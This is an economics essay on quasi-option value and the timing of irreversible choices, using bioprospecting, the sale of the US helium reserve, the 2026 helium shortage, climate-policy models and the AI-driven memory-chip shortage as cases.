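In these models, an untested plant has value only because somebody may later learn what it contains, so its value is a kind of quasi-option value (QOV). The chance of finding something better therefore justifies a large sacrifice only if the resource has few substitutes or somebody has information about where its value lies. The wild relative of corn that Fisher and Hanemann studied meets both conditions. Corn is a major crop with few close wild relatives, and this one is perennial, a trait plant breeders might want.

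The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of the world's ecosystems, is more cautious about such clues. It concludes that people can rarely predict which species will become valuable, so conserving all of them would provide the most opportunities. That is true, but it weakens the financial argument for conserving any particular forest. If nobody can tell a promising species from an ordinary one, no species earns an information rent, and the many alternatives keep the price of each one low.

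Finding a valuable use for a species does not guarantee its safety either. Frisvold and Day-Rubenstein's *Bioprospecting and Biodiversity Conservation* describes how the discovery of taxol affected the Pacific yew. Demand for the drug gave people a reason to value the tree but also to cut it down, and over-harvesting replaced habitat loss as a threat.

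## The US helium reserve and when to sell a stock

It is easier to check whether waiting was worthwhile for helium than for an untested rainforest plant, because helium has long had a market price, while the plant's value depends on discoveries that nobody has made. The United States government stored a large amount of helium in the 1960s for uses that scientists expected to become important. It sold nearly all of this stock between 2003 and 2024, and two years later the world ran short.

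### Why the government bought helium

Nearly all commercial helium comes from natural gas. Helium doesn't burn, so unless a producer separates it first, it escapes into the air when somebody burns the gas as fuel. Anderson (2017), in *Economics, Helium, and the U.S. Federal Helium Reserve*, contrasts it with other by-product minerals, which stay in waste heaps until somebody finds it profitable to go back for them. Air contains only about 5 parts per million of helium. A 1980 model put the cost of extracting it at $7 per thousand cubic feet from the cheapest natural gas and $1,600 from air. (All prices here are per thousand cubic feet.)

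In 1960, Congress authorised the Interior Department to buy and store helium that might otherwise escape. The department signed 22-year contracts with four companies, which built plants to extract the gas (Gerjuoy, 1978, *Helium Conservation*). Between 1962 and 1973, the department bought 32 billion cubic feet of helium for $385 million, or about $12 per thousand cubic feet. It stored the helium in the Bush Dome, a partly depleted gas reservoir near Amarillo, Texas. Supporters of the programme were thinking mainly of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without loss but had to be cooled with liquid helium. They hoped for superconducting power lines, fusion reactors and levitating trains.

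The law required the programme to repay its costs, including interest, within 25 years. In 1961 the department therefore raised its selling price to $35, from a range of $15 to $19, while private producers charged $20 to $25. Federal agencies had to buy from the government, but they needed less than planners had expected, and other customers could buy from private producers. By the end of 1970, the stock was 100 times the programme's annual sales. The department cancelled the contracts in January 1971, but three of the companies sued, and purchases continued until 1973.

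The debt kept growing because the programme could not pay the interest. It rose from $211 million in 1970 to about $1.4 billion by the time Congress passed the Helium Privatization Act of 1996, according to the National Research Council's *The Impact of Selling the Federal Helium Reserve* (2000). The helium had cost $385 million, and most of the rest was interest, though some had paid for pipelines and equipment. The Act required the department to start selling by 2005, offer nearly the whole stock by 2015, and keep only 0.6 billion cubic feet.

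### Hotelling's rule

Interest is a cost of storing helium, because money tied up in the gas cannot earn a return elsewhere. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out what this implies for the price of any resource that can run out.

A resource's *scarcity rent* is its price minus the cost of extracting it, and reflects the resource's value if kept for later. If gas sells for $50 and costs $10 to extract, the rent is $40. An owner who sells today and invests the $40 at 5 per cent will have $42 in a year, so waiting a year is more profitable only if the rent rises above $42.

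Suppose that owners expect next year's rent to be $41. They would all rather sell now, and the extra supply pushes today's rent down to about $39, at which point waiting earns 5 per cent again. If they expect $44, they hold gas back, and today's rent rises to about $42. Owners are willing both to sell and to store only when they expect the rent to grow at the rate of interest. In a competitive market with a constant interest rate r, a rent of R₀ today must therefore become

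R₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ

after t years. At 5 per cent, gas with a rent of $40 must have a rent of about $130 after 24 years to repay the cost of keeping it. The interest rate matters enormously over such a period. At 2 per cent the figure is $64, and at 10 per cent it is $394.

Physical storage costs would raise the required rent further. At 5 per cent interest, a fee of $1 a year would add about $45, because the money spent on each fee could also have earned interest. But the National Research Council judged the direct cost of storing helium to be minimal, so almost the whole cost of holding it was interest.

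Hotelling's rule gives the price path that makes storage worthwhile, but real prices need not follow it. New discoveries can lower the rent, and a few large producers can raise it by holding back supply. The basic rule also leaves out the fact that helium comes mixed with natural gas, which producers extract when people want fuel, whether or not anyone wants the helium. The owner of an untouched gas field can leave both in the ground, but once the gas is on its way to customers, the helium is lost unless someone separates it.

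### A price calculated from a debt

The 1996 Act set a minimum price for the government's helium by dividing the programme's debt by the volume in storage. The debt was $1.4 billion and the government owned 30.5 billion cubic feet, which gives about $46 per thousand cubic feet. The Congressional Research Service calculated about $43. The 2000 report describes that price as roughly 25 per cent above the market price, but it is about a third above the report's own market figure of $32. A later report by the same council put the official price at almost double the private one.

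The formula has some basis in Hotelling's rule. Helium bought for $12 in 1968, roughly the midpoint of the purchases, had to be worth $47 by 1996 to cover its purchase price and 5 per cent annual interest. The official price was close to what the programme needed to break even. But buyers had no reason to pay it, since the government's past costs did not make the gas more useful. If the government had paid twice as much in the 1960s, the formula would have roughly doubled the price of the same helium. The gap between the official and market prices roughly measured how far storage had fallen short of breaking even.

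Congress also tied later increases to consumer prices, which kept the official price constant after inflation. Under Hotelling's rule, the rent should rise 2 to 3 per cent a year faster than inflation at the interest rates of the time. The official price could therefore become too low over time, even if it began too high. The 2000 report calculated that if private prices rose by 3 per cent a year after inflation, they would reach the official price in 2010, and the government's helium would then cap the market price.

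The report predicted less well how much the sales would matter. Its committee expected the reserve to stay largely intact for 10 to 15 years because refiners had cheaper sources, and thought that demand might level off. By contrast, the National Research Council's *Selling the Nation's Helium Reserve* (2010) found that by 2008, five years after sales began, buyers had taken 8.9 billion of the 15.2 billion cubic feet on offer. Private suppliers had raised their prices to the official level, which was $64.75 at the time of the 2010 report, and many contracts used it as a benchmark.

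The 2010 committee blamed the official price both for pushing market prices up and for possibly holding them too low. Both criticisms can be right if they apply to different years. The official price may have been high enough at first to encourage private sellers to charge more, then become a bargain as demand grew. The committee argued that cheap government helium would discourage recycling and the development of new sources. But it acknowledged that direct evidence was sparse, and demand was surging for other reasons.

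The sales had other faults besides the price. Four companies owned the refineries on the government's pipeline, and the National Research Council found that they had bought 96 per cent of the helium sold. Other buyers had no practical way to get theirs refined. The law also required sales in equal annual amounts, although operators of such reservoirs normally reduce output over time to keep water from reaching the wells. The committee urged Congress to consider a slower schedule and a strategic reserve for critical users.

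Congress replaced the fixed price with auctions in the Helium Stewardship Act of 2013, but still required the government to leave the helium business. Goodin (2025) reports in *Helium* that the government held its last auction in 2018 and, in January 2024, sold everything that remained. The buyer, an industrial gas company called Messer, first bid $21 million for 1 billion cubic feet of helium and eventually paid $70 million, or $70 per thousand cubic feet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interior Closes on Federal Helium System Sale to Gas Supplier* (2024). Messer paid another $353 million for 800 million cubic feet along with the gas field, wells and pipeline.

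### How much was worth storing

The economists Dennis Epple and Lester Lave studied the storage question in 1980, before most of the debt built up. They extended Hotelling's model to let owners store helium that nobody needed yet, or extract helium from air later at a much higher cost. They assumed competitive suppliers, almost free storage, demand growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year, and interest rates of 2, 5 or 10 per cent. Their results depended most on the interest rate.

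Later summaries of their work seem to conflict. The 2000 report says they usually found storage desirable, except at high interest rates such as 10 per cent. Anderson reports that they found saving all the helium in natural gas worthwhile only at an interest rate of zero. Both can be true, because some helium is much cheaper to separate than the rest.

The model's own costs show why. Suppose someone spends $7 to separate and save a thousand cubic feet of helium, which will replace helium that would otherwise cost $1,600 to extract from air. At 5 per cent interest, with free storage, this pays if the saved helium is needed within about 111 years. If separation costs $100, the limit falls to 57 years. At 10 per cent interest, the limit is 57 years even when separation costs $7.

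Nobody expected to need helium from air that soon. Gerjuoy estimated that known helium-rich fields could supply the United States for at least a century at the demand of the time, if producers did not let the helium escape first. Poorer and undiscovered fields might extend this to about 1,000 years. Growing demand would shorten both periods, but given these estimates, it seems to have made sense to store the cheapest helium and let some of the rest go.

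Epple and Lave thought that private companies, rather than the government, could store enough helium if they had access to a secure reservoir. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 1982 that even when demand is uncertain, a government has no advantage over private firms unless it can store a resource more cheaply. For most of the programme's life, though, the Bush Dome was the only large store of its kind in the world. Private owners may also store less than society needs if they discount the future more heavily than the public would.

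A 2016 study by Olivier Massol and Omer Rifaat allowed for this difference and for the small number of producers. They assumed a discount rate of 3 per cent for the government and 7 or 10 per cent for other producers. In their simulations, running the reserve for profit until about 2034 could raise more public money, reduce venting and increase global welfare compared with the 2013 Act's schedule. The result supports selling the stock more slowly, but not holding it for ever.

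### The shortage of 2026

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's gas plants, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium. Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 (Goodin, *Helium and Rare Gases*, 2026). By November, the war had cut off about 30 per cent of world supply (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

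Other governments then protected their own users. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned exports on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*). In October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, citing helium's role in making semiconductors as a central reason (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing*). Chipmakers use helium for cooling, among other things, and have no affordable substitute in many steps.

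*Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel 2026) reports that computer chips account for an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of world helium demand, and that the share is rising as companies build more AI systems. Some chipmakers were badly exposed to a loss of Middle Eastern supply. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88 per cent of its imports of helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. But a chemist whom Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any plant closing, and the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix said it had enough in stock.

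Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery outside long-term contracts, roughly tripled. In October helium was trading at $600 to $1,200, according to *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). A rise of that size fits old estimates of demand. A 1974 study found that a 10 per cent price increase reduced helium use by only about 3 per cent. If that relationship held for larger changes, the price would have to reach about 3.3 times its original level to cut use by 30 per cent. Contract customers faced smaller increases. The supplier Nippon Sanso raised its Japanese prices by a little over 30 per cent from July, according to Chiang's *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (2026).

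The people who started the reserve were therefore right that helium would become more valuable, but largely wrong about how. Medical scanners with superconducting magnets did become a major use, but superconducting power lines and levitating trains did not. The immediate cause of the 2026 shortage was the war, not exhausted gas fields. Goodin puts recoverable helium in known US gas reservoirs at 306 billion cubic feet, about a century of US sales at the 2025 rate. The consultant Phil Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. That may be optimistic, since repairs in Qatar could take three to five years.

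### Would storage have repaid its interest?

The table compares the price of crude helium, which still needs purification, with the price needed to cover 5 per cent interest on gas bought for $12 in 1968. Neither column is adjusted for inflation, and the table excludes physical storage costs.

| Year | Price needed to repay interest | Approximate actual price | Annual return since 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
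| 2000 | $57 | $32 | 3.1% |
| 2009 | $89 | $65 | 4.2% |
| 2024 | $184 | $70 | 3.2% |

Storing helium had not returned 5 per cent a year by any of these dates. This test favours storage, because interest rates were well above 5 per cent for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Someone who had stopped buying helium in the 1960s and invested the money would have ended up with more.

That money had been spent by 1996, so the only useful question was what to do with the helium. The $40 in the earlier example lies between the private and official prices in the 2000 report. Messer paid $70 in 2024, a return of about 2.4 per cent a year over 24 years. A 5 per cent return would have required a price of $130. Messer's price may understate the helium's value, because few companies could use gas from the Bush Dome, but it would have had to be nearly twice as high to change the result.

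Waiting two more years would have changed the result. The same gas needed to be worth about $142 in 2026 to repay 26 years of interest. Refined helium had a base price of about $330 in 2025, so a spot price of $600 was an increase of $270. If the owner of crude helium could have captured the whole increase, gas worth $70 in 2024 would have been worth about $340, or about $940 at a spot price of $1,200.

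These figures are rough, and nobody in 2000 could have known the date of the war. A fairer test is how likely a shortage had to seem for storage to be worthwhile. If the gas would be worth $70 in 2026 without a shortage and $340 with one, storage would break even at about a 27 per cent chance of a shortage. If the shortage value were $940, the chance would need to be only 8 per cent. Neither probability looks absurd for a product with so few suppliers. Kornbluth counts the present shortage as the fifth, so an owner might also have had earlier chances to sell at a high price.

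That argument applies much better to a small reserve than to the whole stock. The 30.5 billion cubic feet the government owned in 2000 equalled more than 13 years of Qatar's recent output. Nobody could have sold all of it at the 2026 spot price, because large sales would have brought the price down. Each extra unit matters less when there are already plenty, as with the last of 10,000 plant species. A reserve of three billion cubic feet would have replaced Qatar's output for about 16 months. Keeping it would have cost the government $120 million in lost sales in 2000, at $40 per thousand cubic feet, or about $427 million by 2026 with interest. At $340 per thousand, it would have been worth about $1 billion.

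The public also has a reason to hold such a reserve even if private companies can store helium just as cheaply. Companies that store for a crisis must be able to charge crisis prices, and the Russian and Chinese export controls show how quickly a government can interfere. The market price also leaves out some losses. The 2010 committee informally polled about 40 American research programmes, and interruptions had affected almost half of them during the shortages of 2006 and 2007. Researchers on fixed grants could not outbid larger customers, however valuable their work might eventually have been.

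The 1996 Act is therefore easiest to criticize for its price formula, its rigid schedule and how little helium it kept back. The 0.6 billion cubic feet it kept would have replaced Qatar's output for about three months, and the government sold even that in 2024. The decision to sell most of the stock is easier to defend, because prices had risen too slowly to cover the interest and nothing known at the time required such a large reserve.

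Even a larger reserve could have supplied helium only as fast as its wells could deliver it. Engineers had planned to withdraw about 2.3 billion cubic feet a year during the sell-off, almost exactly Qatar's output in 2025. But pressure in the reservoir fell as the helium came out, and withdrawals in 2024 were about a fifth of the planned rate. A government that wanted insurance against a sudden loss of supply would have needed to maintain the wells and refineries as well as keep the gas.

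## Power plants, emissions and irreversible choices on both sides

A country can preserve a river or a forest mostly by leaving it alone, but to cut carbon emissions by giving up coal, it has to build another source of power. Much of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant stays in the air for a century or more, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the country cannot recover most of what it spends on a nuclear plant or a wind farm, which is a reason to wait until it knows how much damage the carbon would do.

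Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, points out that building a hydroelectric dam is irreversible in two ways, because it destroys the valley and uses up the money, and that both are reasons to wait. In climate policy, the environmental irreversibility is a reason to cut emissions now, while the financial one is a reason to wait. The prospect of better climate science strengthens both arguments, so it doesn't obviously favour either. Yet Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, report that a number of economists had read the early work on irreversibility as a case for stronger cuts today.

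### The effect for all-or-nothing choices

Henry's "irreversibility effect" is a claim about two decision makers who have the same options and the same beliefs today. One expects to learn more than the other before the second choice. The effect holds if the one who expects to learn more makes no greater irreversible use of the resource in the first period. If x* is the best first-period use with more information to come, and x** is the best use with less, the effect holds when

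x* ≤ x**.

Both decision makers are equally uncertain at the start, so any difference between their choices comes from what they expect to learn. Uncertainty alone can also change the best choice, so a study that compares an uncertain world with a certain one does not test the effect of expecting to learn.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when the effect holds. He counts one source of information as better than another if every user, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it. When the choice is all-or-nothing, someone who goes ahead has nothing left to decide, so V(now) in the two-period model is the same however much they learn. Better information can only raise the value of holding back, so it may turn a decision to go ahead into a decision to hold back, but never the reverse. This is true whatever the decision maker's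 attitude to risk.

### When the choice is how much to use

A country can choose any level of emissions between none and unlimited, and each level leaves something to decide later. Learning therefore raises the value of every first-period choice, and the question is which one gains most.

Epstein's condition concerns how the last unit used today affects what the decision maker can expect in the second period. That effect depends on what they believe by then. With learning, their later beliefs could be more or less hopeful than today's, but the possibilities average out to today's beliefs. If the unit's effect is worse on average across those possible beliefs than under today's, the decision maker should use less today.

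Let π be the probabilities the decision maker gives to the outcomes after hearing the news. Let J(x₁, π) be the best expected second-period welfare after a first-period use of x₁, and let J′ be the change in J from a small increase in x₁.

- If J′ is concave in π, so that spreading out beliefs can only lower its average, then x* ≤ x**.
- If J′ is convex in π, so that spreading out beliefs can only raise its average, then x* ≥ x**.
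- If J′ is neither, some information will raise the best first-period use and other information will lower it.

Epstein's example of the first case is a planner who can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Sparing a hectare today brings a gain later if news shows that it is worth more as a farm, and nothing otherwise, because the planner then paves it anyway. More informative news makes large gains more likely without adding any losses, so a planner who expects it paves less today.

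The argument works because paving land today affects later welfare only by limiting what the planner can choose. A tonne of emissions released today also adds directly to later damage, and the harm it does depends on how much people emit afterwards.

Suppose a country emits a today and b next period, where b cannot be negative because nobody can remove carbon from the air. The emissions bring benefits of a − a²/2 and b − b²/2, and cause damage of θ(a + b)²/2. The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. One more unit emitted today adds θ(a + b) to later damage.

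If the country will not learn θ, it plans for the average value of 1. Its best choice of b brings total emissions to (1 + a)/2, so the last unit emitted today does expected harm of (1 + a)/2. If the country will learn θ, there is an even chance that the last unit does no harm. Otherwise, the country chooses a lower b that brings total emissions to (1 + a)/3, and the last unit does harm of 2(1 + a)/3. The expected harm is therefore (1 + a)/3, a third less than without learning.

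The last unit brings a benefit today of 1 − a. Setting this equal to the expected harm gives a = 1/3 without learning and a = 1/2 with it. The country that expects to learn should emit 50% more today because, if the news is bad, it can cut its later emissions, in this case to exactly zero. If the bad news were any worse, the country would want to remove carbon but could not, which would be a reason to emit less today.

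### What the climate models found

Ulph and Ulph proved that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot establish whether expecting better information calls for larger or smaller emissions cuts today. They derived a separate condition under which it calls for larger cuts. In a working-paper version, they also added learning to an existing empirical model of the climate and the economy. For most parameter values, the best policy was to cut emissions less today if better information was coming.

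That model concerned the carbon, while *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) covers both irreversibilities. A country may want to emit less in case the damage is lasting, or to invest less in equipment that may turn out to be wasted. Ha-Duong quotes Kolstad's conclusion, from an earlier simulation, that the irreversibility of investment had the stronger effect, excluding catastrophes.

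Ha-Duong compared starting emissions cuts early with delaying them for about two decades. After that time, a government would learn whether climate damage was high or low and choose a limit for carbon dioxide in the air. In his central case, starting early cost more than delaying by 0.51 per cent of one year's world output if the government planned without expecting to learn, and by 0.26 per cent if it allowed for learning. Allowing for learning therefore halved the extra cost of acting early, a gain worth about $50 billion, but delay was still cheaper.

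Learning favoured the early start in six of the ten sets of assumptions that Ha-Duong tried. He chose the ten to explore the model, so they do not imply a 60 per cent probability, but they show which assumptions matter. One is how long an energy system takes to change. Learning favoured delay when the characteristic time was 20 years, but early cuts when it was 50 or 200 years, because a country that started late would find it very expensive to catch up. Saphores and Carr found that the amount of environmental uncertainty matters too. In their model, a small amount has no simple effect, but when uncertainty is large enough a country should curb emissions at once.

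These models mostly assume that information arrives with time, whatever anyone does. But some of it comes from warming itself, which could be a reason to favour higher emissions. Ha-Duong doubted that this mattered much, because even the most extreme cuts then under consideration would have lowered the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, against an expected rise of about 120 since before industrialisation. Cutting emissions also teaches people what the cuts cost. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, conclude that the best carbon price should grow faster than the economy while past warming is too slight to reveal the true long-run damage, and more slowly once warming begins to reveal it.

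### Prudence and risk aversion

The country in the emissions example did not mind risk. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied people who do. They considered a good that people enjoy today but that may prove harmful as it accumulates, and compared two economies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientific progress.

That economy has a reason to consume more today, because it will make better decisions later and can expect to be better off. It also has a reason to consume less, because responding to what it learns will make its future more variable, and people often save more when that happens.

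Gollier and colleagues found that the second reason wins only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion, A, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Prudence, P, measures how strongly they save in response to risk. If v is the utility of consumption, and primes mark its successive derivatives, then A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″, and the condition is

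P ≥ 2A.

This condition determines the direction when the risk is small, when there are only two possible levels of damage, or when v belongs to a family of functions that economists often use. In the simplest members of that family, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. Then A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so evidence about people's attitudes to risk does not show whether the condition holds.

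In their simulations, Gollier and colleagues then added a rule that nobody can remove the harmful substance. With γ at 0.5, people who expected the best information considered cut today's consumption from 10 to 4 without the rule and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 1, learning made no difference until the rule became a real constraint, and then it reduced consumption. With γ at 2, learning raised consumption without the rule. With the rule, it raised or lowered consumption depending on how much people expected to learn. Many climate models assume that γ is 1, which Gollier and colleagues suggest may be why learning hardly mattered in those models.

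### Costs instead of prohibitions

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, looked for every model in which information always shifts the best first-period use in the same direction. They found that such models are rare. For most payoff functions, the best first-period use can rise or fall depending on the information.

The emissions problem is one of the exceptions if the decision maker is neutral towards risk and no limit on later emissions gets in the way. The direction then depends on how sharply the curves for benefits and damage bend, and on how quickly the bend itself changes. Let G(b) be the benefit of next period's emissions and θD(a + b) the damage. Learning raises today's emissions if

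(2A_G − P_G) + (2A_D − P_D) > 0,

where A_G = −G″/G′, P_G = −G‴/G″, A_D = D″/D′ and P_D = D‴/D″. The first bracket has the same form as Gollier and colleagues' comparison of prudence with twice risk aversion, although nobody in this model dislikes risk. With quadratic curves, as in the example above, both P terms are zero and learning raises emissions. Salanié and Treich note that suitable logarithmic curves remove the effect and square-root curves reverse it. Such curves can be hard to tell apart in data, so a modeller may settle the answer by choosing one for convenience.

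Salanié and Treich also found that the classic result depends on treating irreversibility as a prohibition. In Arrow and Fisher's model, nobody can restore developed land at any price. When Salanié and Treich replaced the prohibition with a cost that rises smoothly, the direction of the effect became ambiguous even for a risk-neutral forest owner. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, likewise found no general answer when an owner can restore land at a fixed cost per unit. The restoration cost limits how much the owner can lose by developing too much, so good news can matter more than bad. Mäler suggested that such results may explain why serious scholars disagreed about climate policy.

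One argument for caution does not depend on learning. Mäler considered a planner who does not know whether a change is reversible. If the benefits of each period are separate, the best amount of development lies between the best amounts for a reversible and an irreversible change, and it falls as irreversibility becomes more likely.

### A defence of the effect

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that critics had given up on the effect too easily. A revised version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, also concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

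Their first argument, a logical one, is that conditions such as those of Gollier and colleagues guarantee the effect, but the effect may still occur when those conditions aren't met. This is right when Epstein's theorem gives no answer, but it doesn't help when his opposite condition holds, because learning then never reduces first-period use.

In their second argument, Narain and colleagues change the definition. Epstein had described a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. He found that learning could raise or lower the best amount of machinery. Narain and colleagues answer that the most flexible amount of machinery varies too. A small factory can produce the widest range of output if workers can easily replace machines, and a large one can if they cannot. In both cases, learning moves the firm towards the more flexible factory.

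This supports the claim that learning favours flexibility, but not the simpler claim that learning favours committing less. Salanié and Treich dispute even the claim about flexibility. They find that learning favours choices that look less flexible and make later mistakes more harmful, because a better-informed decision maker will make fewer mistakes.

Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions, which they consider special. One involves an unusually shaped payoff function, and the other involves savers who are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In standard utility functions, γ governs both this unwillingness and risk aversion. When Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations, the unwillingness caused the failure. That supports Kolstad's view that risk aversion is a separate matter.

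The emissions example does not seem to fit either exception. Its payoffs have an ordinary shape and add up over time, yet learning moves the country further from zero emissions, the level that leaves it the most room later. The example is consistent with another condition in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, under which the effect holds if information is worth more to someone who has stayed more flexible. Here information is worth more to the less flexible country. Its value is (1 + a)²/12, where a is the amount already emitted, or about 0.15 for a country that has emitted 1/3 and 0.19 for one that has emitted 1/2.

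### One power plant and two resale values

A choice about a single plant shows how the two irreversibilities compete. A government can replace a coal plant with a clean one today for $100 million, or burn coal for one more period and then decide again. Climate damage is equally likely to turn out severe or mild. If it is severe, one period of coal does $80 million of damage and two periods do $200 million, because the carbon accumulates. If it is mild, coal does no damage. The two plants cost the same to run, and there is no discounting.

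The government can't fully reverse either first-period choice. If it waits, the carbon emitted in that period stays in the air. If it builds the clean plant, it can later sell the plant and return to coal, but it recovers only part of the price.

Without learning, building and waiting have the same expected cost. A government that builds will keep the plant, at a cost of $100 million, while one that waits will go on burning coal, with an even chance of $200 million in damage. The next table shows what happens if the government learns before the second period how severe the damage is.

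| First choice | Cost if damage is severe | Cost if damage is mild | Expected cost with learning | Saving from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, with 10% of the price recoverable | $100m | $90m | $95m | $5m |
| Build, with 30% of the price recoverable | $100m | $70m | $85m | $15m |
| Wait | $180m | $0 | $90m | $10m |

If the government builds a clean plant right away, it later keeps the plant if damage is severe and sells it if damage is mild. If it waits, it builds the plant only if damage is severe, and by then the delay has caused $80 million of damage.

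The government should wait if it can recover 10 per cent of the plant's price and build if it can recover 30 per cent. The climate risk, the price and the information are the same in both cases. The choice changes when the recoverable share passes 20 per cent.

The last column is the quasi-option value (QOV) of each first choice. In Traeger's model, only holding back has a QOV. Here both choices have one. Neither can be negative, but expected learning favours only the choice with the larger QOV. Ha-Duong measures the option value of early cuts as the difference between the two QOVs, which here is −$5 million at the lower resale value and $5 million at the higher one. The QOV of waiting is $10 million in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to tell whether learning favours waiting or building.

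## Memory chips for AI and capacity that cannot be saved for later

Someone who kept helium in a reservoir in 2000 could still sell it in 2026, but nobody can store computing time, so leaving AI chips idle does not save their work for a better purpose. The factories that supply those chips could have made something else, however, and in 2025 and 2026 they could not make enough for both AI companies and everyone else. The value of waiting depends on whether the decision is about an hour of computing, a production line or a new data centre.

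### Why ordinary memory ran short

Computers hold the data they are working on in memory called DRAM. Phones, laptops and most servers use ordinary DRAM chips, of which DDR5 is a common standard. The processors that train and run AI models need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked and wired together so that data moves much faster. Manufacturers cut both kinds from the same silicon wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* reports an estimate by an engineer at the memory maker Micron that the wafer area used for one gigabyte of HBM could produce about three gigabytes of DDR5.

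Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It projects that data centres will use about 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for only part of that share. Cloud companies also decided in late 2025 to buy much more DDR5 for the servers that run trained AI models, according to *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) from the market research firm TrendForce.

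The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). Prices were still rising in the autumn, but more slowly. Tom's Hardware attributes the slowdown to electronics makers being unable to pass on any more of the cost, rather than to better supply.

Device sales fell much further than analysts had expected. In December 2025 the market research firm IDC put the worst case for 2026 at a 5.2 per cent fall in smartphone shipments, in its *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). A year later it expected a fall of 14 per cent in 2026, to 1.09 billion phones, and another 12.6 per cent in 2027, to 953 million, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The article reports a similar IDC forecast for PCs, with shipments falling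 to 227 million in 2027. Counterpoint Research expects a slightly smaller fall in phone shipments, to about 81 per cent of their 2025 level in 2027, compared with the 75 per cent or so that IDC's figures imply. It expects them to recover to 86 per cent in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

Long-term contracts make it harder for other buyers to get memory. IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. It expects no relief until the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). SK Hynix, which has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, expects the shortage to last until 2030. TrendForce thinks DRAM will stay scarce throughout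 2027 but that prices may level off in the second half. It expects a surplus of flash memory much sooner, with prices falling from the second quarter (金融界, *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓*, 2026).

### What can be saved and what can be reversed

The six premises of the waiting model give different answers for computing time, production lines and data centres.

| Premise | An hour of computing | A memory production line | Money for a new data centre |
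|---|---|---|---|
| The use is rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is unused today can be used later | No | Only the line, not the lost output | Yes |
| The choice is irreversible | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Future values are uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting brings information | Too late to use | Yes | Partly |
| Whoever waits keeps the option | No | Yes, unless contracts commit the output | Not if others take the chips or the power |

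Under the second premise, leaving a chip idle for an hour has no quasi-option value (QOV), because the hour cannot be saved for later. The ordinary cost-benefit test therefore applies, and it should compare different uses of the same hour, such as running a medical model or an advertising model. The results of computing can often be kept, so a company that trains a model today can use it later.

Leaving a chip idle does save some inputs, mainly electricity and the fuel used to generate it. Hotelling's rule, under which scarcity rent rises at the interest rate, can apply to natural gas or helium because their owners can choose when to sell. A data centre's owner cannot save today's computing time to sell next year, so nothing makes its price rise with interest, and the price can be very high one year and collapse the next.

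Memory chips fall in between, because people can store them. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts of DRAM price rises for each quarter of 2027, from 5 to 10 per cent in the first to 0 to 5 per cent in the last. The midpoints compound to about 19 per cent over the year, and the lowest figures to 8 per cent. At those rates, storing memory would earn more than most interest rates, for anyone who could buy it at the contract price and sell before a glut. TechSpot reports that some data-centre operators are securing chips before they have the power to run them. Such stockpiling makes the present shortage worse, and it is riskier than storing helium because chips become outdated.

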